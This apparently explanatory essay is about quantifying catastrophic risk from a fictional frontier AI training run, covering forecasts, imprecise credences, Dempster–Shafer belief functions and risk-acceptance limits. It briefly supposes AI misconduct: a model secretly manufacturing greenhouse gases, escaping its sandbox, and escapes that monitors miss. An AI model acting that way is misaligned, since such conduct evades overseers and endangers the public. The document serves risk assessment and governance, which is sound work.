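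Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence against relying on such forecasts is how little forecasters agree. They discuss the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which, according to Hadshar, brought together 169 forecasters, 80 of them superforecasters. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction caused by AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less. The participants had months and a financial incentive to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. Averaging such estimates doesn't help if the forecasters all share the same bias. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect they do, because people who worry about AI are more likely to join these groups.

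They also think the scoring rules encourage high answers, since the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that happens. But they note in a footnote that a forecaster who is unsure of a probability does best under these rules by reporting the mean of her range. The head of safety should report the mean anyway, so a high answer need not be an exaggeration.

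Data on smaller disasters may not make the forecasts more reliable either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal considers counting deaths from AI and extending the trend, as researchers have done with terrorist attacks. There are far too few deaths to establish a trend, and even a reliable trend would describe today's systems instead of the future ones people worry about.

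Two writers in the Breakthrough Journal, who have spent much of their careers questioning predictions of environmental disaster, criticize the numbers for a different reason. They want people to examine the steps by which AI might cause harm before arguing about the overall probability. They cite a 2025 RAND Corporation study that ruled out human extinction through nuclear war because there are too few warheads, though hundreds of millions or even billions might die. The study found it plausible, however, that AI could cause extinction by secretly manufacturing greenhouse gases. The writers ask why an AI that could take over factories to heat the planet couldn't also build more warheads. They conclude that safety debates should concentrate on catastrophes, including those that fall well short of extinction.

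The head of safety has already followed much of this advice by setting her threshold at a thousand deaths and dividing the danger into steps. They point out that the prominent incidents all involved models in settings designed by developers to test the models' limits, and that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in released models with reasonable safeguards. That may reassure customers, but she has less reason to share their confidence about training, because her definition of a catastrophe includes harm during the run.

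### A decision without a number

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a 2024 reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities as a supplement to other tools, partly because they let people see who predicts AI progress accurately. That helps with progress, but a catastrophe may never provide a score. A better reply is that somebody has to decide anyway. Suppose a run would bring benefits worth $1 billion if it went well and would cost $100 billion if it ended in catastrophe. If the developer cares only about the average result, starting makes sense only if its credence p in a catastrophe satisfies

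(1 − p) × $1 billion > p × $100 billion

which means p has to be below about 1%. A developer that starts the run while refusing to discuss probabilities is still acting as if the risk is below that level. Cancelling the run would imply the opposite judgement, on the same assumptions.

The same reply applies to governments. Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development and say they would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader replied under their essay that someone who thinks the risk is impossible to estimate can't be confident that restrictions would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that work across a range of estimates and still help if the risk is negligible. The reader wanted those policies to also help if the risk is high.

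This reply shows only that a decision involves some weighing of the risk, not how much weight the risk should get. A developer who starts the run in the example could hold a credence of 0.9% or one in a billion. The reply also gives no reason to prefer the panel's figure to the dashboard's, or either of them to the head of safety's own. And the developer would collect much of the $1 billion, while strangers would bear most of the $100 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for a justification that the public could accept therefore still applies when a company asks a government to allow such a run.

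## Reporting a number or a range, and deciding whether to train

The head of safety now has to decide what to put in front of her board. Her credence in a catastrophe is 0.13% with the allowance for a flawed argument and 0.029% without it. She could report one credence and show the distribution behind it, report a range of credences, or report how strongly the evidence points each way. With illustrative figures, the board might read:

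| Form of report | What the board reads |
|---|---|
| One credence with its distribution | 0.13%, nearly four-fifths of it from the possibility that the safety argument is flawed, with a table of the possible values of θ |
| A range of credences | Between 0.03% and 2% |
| Belief and plausibility | Belief in a catastrophe 0.05%, plausibility 62% |

The board can act most easily on a single credence, because it can multiply the number by a loss or compare it with a limit. The usual complaint is that nobody's opinion is that exact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of someone asked how strongly they believe that the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080. If they answer 0.75, they will struggle to explain why they didn't answer 0.7497. The head of safety would find it just as hard to explain choosing 0.13% over 0.12%.

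### Credence as a committee

Some philosophers therefore represent a person's opinion by a set of credence functions, an approach called imprecise credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee. Each member has exact credences that obey the laws of probability and updates them by conditionalizing on new evidence. The range to report runs from the lowest credence on the committee to the highest.

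A range of probabilities can make sense of some common choices that no single probability assignment can. In a problem devised by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds thirty red marbles and sixty that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet against red than against blue. No single assignment supports both preferences, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires it to be less probable. A range can give red a probability of exactly one third and blue anything from zero to two thirds. Someone who judges each bet by its lowest probability of winning within that range will have both preferences.

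But people may choose this way because they suspect that whoever offers the bet has filled the urn to their disadvantage, not because they have imprecise credences.

### Chances known only to lie in an interval

Lewis's Principal Principle applies when you suppose that the chance is known. Say the head of safety knows only that θ lies between one in a million and one in ten. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, discusses the philosopher Roger White's extension of the principle to cases like this. Under White's rule, if you don't know the chance, your credence must be a range that covers every value your evidence leaves open. The head of safety would have to report a range from 0.0001% to 10%.

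This can throw away useful evidence. Suppose an urn contains coins of unknown bias, but for every coin that favours heads there is another that favours tails equally strongly. A coin drawn from the urn could have any chance of heads, yet your credence in heads should be exactly one half. Vallinder therefore revises the rule so that the committee has a member for every distribution over the chances that fits the evidence, and each member averages the chances using their own distribution.

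If the head of safety's evidence fixes how much credence belongs in each part of the interval, the revised rule gives her a much narrower range. Suppose her evidence requires 90% credence that θ is at most 1 in 1,000,000, 9% that it is between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 1,000, and 1% that it is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. Her expected chance must then lie between about 0.001% and 0.109%.

Someone who prefers a single number can spread their credence evenly over the interval and use the average. *Justifying the Principle of Interval Constraints* (2013) defends this with a large set of urns in which the share of one kind of item is spread evenly between zero and one half. A gambler who bets on every draw of that item at a probability of one quarter will roughly break even. The defence assumes that chances in nature are also spread evenly, which nobody has shown for training runs. The average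 also depends on the scale on which the credence is spread evenly, as with the all-purpose priors.

An event might also have no exact chance, rather than an exact chance that nobody knows. Hoek (2020), in *Chance and the Continuum Hypothesis*, describes a proposal by Alan Hájek and others on which the chance of such an event is an interval. If you know the interval and your other evidence is admissible, your credence should be that interval.

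Hoek objects that no amount of data seems able to identify the interval. If a lamp with a hidden random mechanism blinks 81 times in 100 trials, we would normally conclude that its chance of blinking is about 80%. But if chances can be intervals, the chance might run from 79% to 81%, from 50% to 90%, or from 0% to 100%, and nobody has explained how to tell which. The developer's fifty clean runs would raise the same problem. The head of safety can avoid it by using her range to describe her own uncertainty about an exact θ.

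### Ranges that never narrow

Evidence ought to narrow a range, but it may not if the committee is too inclusive. Suppose the head of safety wants to assume nothing, so she admits every beta prior for θ. Before any runs, the members' expected chances cover everything between 0 and 1. After fifty clean runs, a member whose prior has parameters a and b has an expected chance of

a / (a + b + 50)

The credence of the member with the uniform prior falls from 50% to 1.9%, but that of a member with a = 100,000 and b = 1 falls only from 99.999% to 99.95%. Since a can be as large as you like, there is always a member whose credence stays arbitrarily close to 1, so the range would still be 0 to 1 even after a million clean runs.

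Philosophers call this belief inertia. James Joyce, a leading defender of imprecise credence, accepts that it happens in some cases. Vallinder argues that it would affect almost all our beliefs, because someone who starts with hardly any evidence has little reason to rule out any prior.

The statistician Peter Walley restricted the committee by giving every member's prior the same weight, measured in observations. With a prior weight of 2, a and b must add up to 2, though the member's expected chance before any runs, t, can be anything from 0 to 1. After n clean runs it becomes

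2t / (2 + n)

so fifty clean runs leave a range from 0 to 2/52, or 3.8%. After 500 clean runs, the top of the range is 0.4%. Bringing it down to 0.1% would take nearly 2,000.

Walley's range narrows, but only because he chose a weight. After fifty clean runs, the top of the range would be 2.0% with a weight of 1 and 17% with a weight of 10. The developer's records can't show which weight is right. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes the resulting dilemma for people who want their beliefs to reflect only their evidence, because escaping inertia seems to require something besides evidence. Vallinder concludes that they must accept a largely subjective starting committee, and so lose much of their advantage over people who choose a single prior. Seamus Bradley is more hopeful, and argues that some imprecise models do better than ordinary probability when we judge them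 on learning, coherence and ignoring irrelevant differences in how someone presents a problem.

A range can also widen no matter what its owner learns, which philosophers call dilation. Suppose an engineer tosses a fair coin, and every member of the committee has a credence of 50% in heads. The members' credences that an old log records a sandbox escape range from 10% to 90%, and they treat the coin and the log as independent. The engineer has seen both, but will tell the head of safety only whether "heads" and "the log records an escape" are both true or both false, or exactly one is true.

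If they match, each member's credence in heads becomes equal to their credence in an escape, and if they don't, it becomes one minus that credence. Either way, the range for heads widens from exactly 50% to 10–90%. So she knows before the engineer speaks that her credence in heads will become less precise. Defenders can reply that either answer links the coin to something she knows little about, but it is still strange that she could keep a more precise credence by refusing to listen.

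A more practical problem is that the board can't decide whether to train from the range alone. In the earlier example of a $1 billion benefit and a $100 billion catastrophe, the run was worth starting only if the credence in catastrophe was below about 1%, and a range from 0.03% to 2% includes values on both sides of that figure.

*Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) lists several criteria for such cases. If an option must have the best expected value according to every committee member, neither starting nor cancelling the run qualifies. If one member's judgment is enough, both qualify. A stricter criterion requires an option's lowest expected value to be greater than the other's highest, and neither option meets it. The board could instead compare the options by their worst expected values, and it would then cancel the run. But that would give the most pessimistic member complete control,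 and people would then argue about who belongs on the committee.

The head of safety can avoid these problems by reporting one credence, along with a range showing how much it changes when she changes her assumptions.

### Belief and plausibility

Lohn (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that probability is a poor tool when ignorance matters more than randomness. He proposes a different kind of report, based on the theory of belief functions, also known as Dempster–Shafer theory.

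He illustrates it with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. Only one face is certain to have a star, so your *belief* in a star on the next roll is 1/6. The three unseen faces could also have stars, so the *plausibility* of a star is 4/6. If you estimate the probability from the faces you have seen, you get 1/3. The gap between belief and plausibility represents your ignorance, and if you saw all six faces, the three numbers would be the same.

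Lohn writes such an opinion as three numbers that add up to one. For a catastrophe they are C, the certainty that it will happen; N, the certainty that it won't; and I, the ignorance left over. Belief is C, plausibility is C + I, and he calculates the probability as

C / (C + N)

Two very different opinions can therefore give the same probability:

| C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
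|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

Someone with the opinion in the top row thinks they know everything relevant, while someone with the opinion in the bottom row knows almost nothing, but both would report 25% if asked only for a probability. Lohn also shows that two groups could report 0.1% and 25% yet have the same belief in a catastrophe and differ only in how strong they think the case against it is.

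The probability in the bottom row is sensitive to small changes. Moving 0.001 from ignorance to catastrophe raises C to 0.002 and the probability from 25% to 40%. With no evidence either way, the formula becomes 0/0, which is undefined. Someone could instead divide the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, which would give a probability of 5/12 for the star and almost 50% for the catastrophe in the bottom row.

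Combining experts' estimates is harder still. Lohn imagines one expert who is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another who is 20% certain. If their evidence is independent and both assign the rest of their certainty to no catastrophe, multiplying their figures gives 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 for agreement on a catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 for agreement on none. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards it and divides the other two figures by 0.71 so that they sum to 1, while Yager's rule counts it as ignorance.

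| What the rest of each expert's figure means | Rule | Combined belief | Combined plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |
| The same, with each expert treated as 30% reliable | Dempster's | 7.8% | 58% |
| The same, with each expert treated as 30% reliable | Yager's | 7.6% | 59% |

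The combined belief varies tenfold, depending on what the experts meant and which rule the analyst prefers. If the experts formed their opinions from the same articles, neither rule is suitable, and Lohn recommends a method closer to averaging.

He acknowledges that the theory can produce paradoxes, and cites the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. Suppose two investigators disagree about how a model escaped its sandbox. One is 99% certain of a software bug and 1% certain of a stolen password. The other is 99% certain of a careless engineer and 1% certain of a stolen password. The password is the only explanation both consider possible, so Dempster's rule makes it 100% certain, though both thought it very unlikely. Multiplying their opinions as independent evidence in ordinary probability gives the same result, so the problem is partly that each investigator completely ruled out the other's preferred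 explanation. Yager's rule avoids the false certainty by assigning 99.99% to ignorance, but this gives little guidance on how to fix the sandbox.

A board also needs an extra rule before it can act on belief and plausibility. Suppose it won't accept a risk above 0.1%, and the head of safety reports a belief of 0.05% and a plausibility of 62%, so the limit lies between them. Lohn's formula converts the pair to 0.13%, but dividing the ignorance equally gives about 31%. Plausibility is high for almost any unfamiliar danger, so a board that stopped whenever plausibility was high would hardly ever start anything.

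Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is and how strong the evidence against it is. The head of safety could answer both questions in a paragraph below her 0.13% figure, without using the rest of the theory.

### The cost of waiting

The board usually has options besides starting the run or cancelling it. Suppose it could postpone the run for three months, at a cost of $30 million, while engineers build better barriers. As before, a catastrophe would cost $100 billion.

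At 0.029%, the expected loss from the run is $29 million. Even a delay that removed the risk completely would cost more than it saved. At 0.13%, the expected loss is about $130 million. The barriers from the earlier example would cut her 2% for a flawed argument to 0.5%. Since she gives a flaw a 5% chance, they would reduce the expected loss by

0.05 × (0.02 − 0.005) × $100 billion = $75 million

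so the delay would be worth more than twice its cost. Whether to wait therefore depends on the allowance for a flawed argument.

Waiting could also add risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the delay would lead a careless rival to attempt a comparable run it would not otherwise have attempted, and that this run would have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. That would add 0.1 percentage points of risk, more than the 0.075 points that the barriers remove. Developers have an interest in believing this about their rivals, so the board should ask for evidence that the rival is both close behind and more dangerous.

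Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, warn that this kind of cost-benefit analysis works poorly for safety-critical decisions when uncertainty is high, and for harms that are difficult to price. One alternative they describe, robust decision making, tests each option against many possible futures and several measures of success. For example, the board could prefer the delay if its results would be tolerable whether the barriers proved important or useless.

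### Limits on acceptable risk

A board can also set a limit in advance. With an illustrative limit of 0.1% per run, the developer could start if the estimated chance of catastrophe were 0.029%, but not if it were 0.13%. If she keeps the 5% chance of a serious flaw, her total crosses the limit when the chance of catastrophe given a flaw exceeds about 1.45%. She guessed 2%, and few people could confidently tell 1.45% from 2%. If outside reviewers with full access found no flaw, her total would fall to about 0.07% by the earlier calculation, which is below the limit. The board therefore has a good reason to commission a review before it decides.

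In some older industries, regulators set the limits. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the US aviation standard allows a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in 1,000,000 as broadly acceptable. If the fictional developer made twenty independent runs a year at 0.13% each, its yearly risk would be about 2.6%. That is more than 250 times the 1 in 10,000 limit, and the outcome could involve a thousand deaths.

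Frontier AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. If tests show that a model can do something dangerous, such as give serious help with a biological weapon, the developer has to add certain safeguards or stop. Capabilities are easier to test than probabilities of disaster, but Ziosi and colleagues point out that these thresholds mainly show whether a harm is possible. They often leave out outside conditions, such as how many people would try to misuse the model, so a developer can't use them to decide whether 0.13% is too high.

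In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the published safety policies of twelve developers. None expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. Some defined the severity. xAI specified more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse, and OpenAI specified death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But OpenAI did not make clear what probability it would accept. Google DeepMind set no acceptance criteria for misalignment because it regarded its thresholds for that risk as exploratory.

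Regulators have asked developers for risk criteria without specifying an acceptable probability. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to apply risk acceptance criteria with a safety margin that allows for assessment errors and safeguard failures. They can state the risk estimate as a probability distribution, a score or a word such as "moderate". California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what counts as a violation. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and OpenAI's September training guidelines, discussed earlier, seem no more specific about an acceptable probability.

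More exact limits are still only proposals. Ziosi and colleagues describe proposals for numerical risk tiers tied to particular scenarios, and for safety cases that show the probability of catastrophe is below an agreed limit while a model is in use. Others propose that the public help choose the limit.

Even a numerical limit can fail if the board applies it carelessly. If a developer allows a 0.1% risk for each of ten separate dangers, the total can approach 1%. Some developers instead limit the risk a new model adds compared with their previous model or a competitor's, and Ziosi and colleagues worry that the overall risk could rise unnoticed. If each model may be 10% riskier than the last, the twenty-fifth successor can be almost eleven times as risky as the original.

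### When the stakes are very high

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. In expected-loss terms, if the catastrophe in the $1 billion example cost $10 trillion instead of $100 billion, the run would be worth starting only if our credence in the catastrophe were below about 0.01%.

Price concludes that the two sides of a safety debate shouldn't have to meet the same standard of proof. An emergency department treats many patients for heart attacks they aren't having, because missing a real one is far worse than a false alarm. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster seals warned that the cold could make the seals fail. NASA officials challenged the warning, the company's managers overruled the engineers, and all seven crew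 members died. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000, while engineers estimated about 1 in 100.

For AI that might threaten the whole species, Price suggests a very crude upper bound on acceptable risk, taken from commercial aviation. About three serious accidents a year among 100,000 flights a day is roughly one per ten million flights. He doesn't specify what corresponds to a flight, which could be a training run, a model or a year. He treats the figure as a maximum because even a one in ten million chance of killing eight billion people is 800 expected deaths.

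The obvious objection is that tiny probabilities could then block almost any project. Someone would only need to describe a large enough disaster, since no one can prove that its probability is zero. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. Price grants that the objection is reasonable, but answers that we have to rely on the expertise of the people who raise the alarm. He adds that the probabilities people have claimed for AI disaster are far from tiny. Critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor will not be satisfied by that answer, because they think no such probability is reliable enough to guide policy.

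The head of safety's 0.13% isn't tiny, so the objection gives her no reason to ignore it. But it does show a problem with using one in ten million as a limit on runs. The possibility of a flawed argument alone contributes 0.1%, which is 10,000 times the limit. Even with the second, independent argument considered earlier, the contribution would be 0.005%, still 500 times the limit. A board that adopted this limit should recognise that it would in practice be banning frontier runs until barriers improved enormously, though it might have good reasons to do so.

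Price's principle is easier to apply to smaller precautions. It sets a threshold for taking a risk seriously, which the board can do by paying for a review or a better alarm without giving up the training run.

### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer could work through the head of safety's report with these questions. The answers are for the fictional run.

| Item | What to ask | The developer's answer |
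|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Would two people agree on whether it had happened? | At least 1,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three years of the start, with the model's outputs or actions a necessary step |
| Unit | Is the figure per run, per model or per year? | Per run, with restarts counted as part of the same run |
| Prior | Which possible values of θ did she consider, and why those? | One in a million (90%), 1 in 1,000 (9%) and 1 in 10 (1%), chosen by judgement |
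| Evidence | How much is the record worth for this run? | Fifty clean runs, with a 20% chance that they are irrelevant. She counted recent runs in full, and correcting this would raise 0.029% to about 0.032% |
| Flaw term | How likely is a serious error, and how dangerous would the run be then? | 5% and 2%, which add 0.1 percentage points |
| Sensitivity | Which assumptions could reverse the decision? | Other reasonable flaw terms give 0.03% to 2%. The total falls below the 0.1% limit if the 2% is really under about 1.45% |
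| What would change the number | What could she learn before the start, and how far would it move her? | A full-access review that found no flaw would lower 0.13% to about 0.07%. Discovering an escape that the monitors had missed would raise it |
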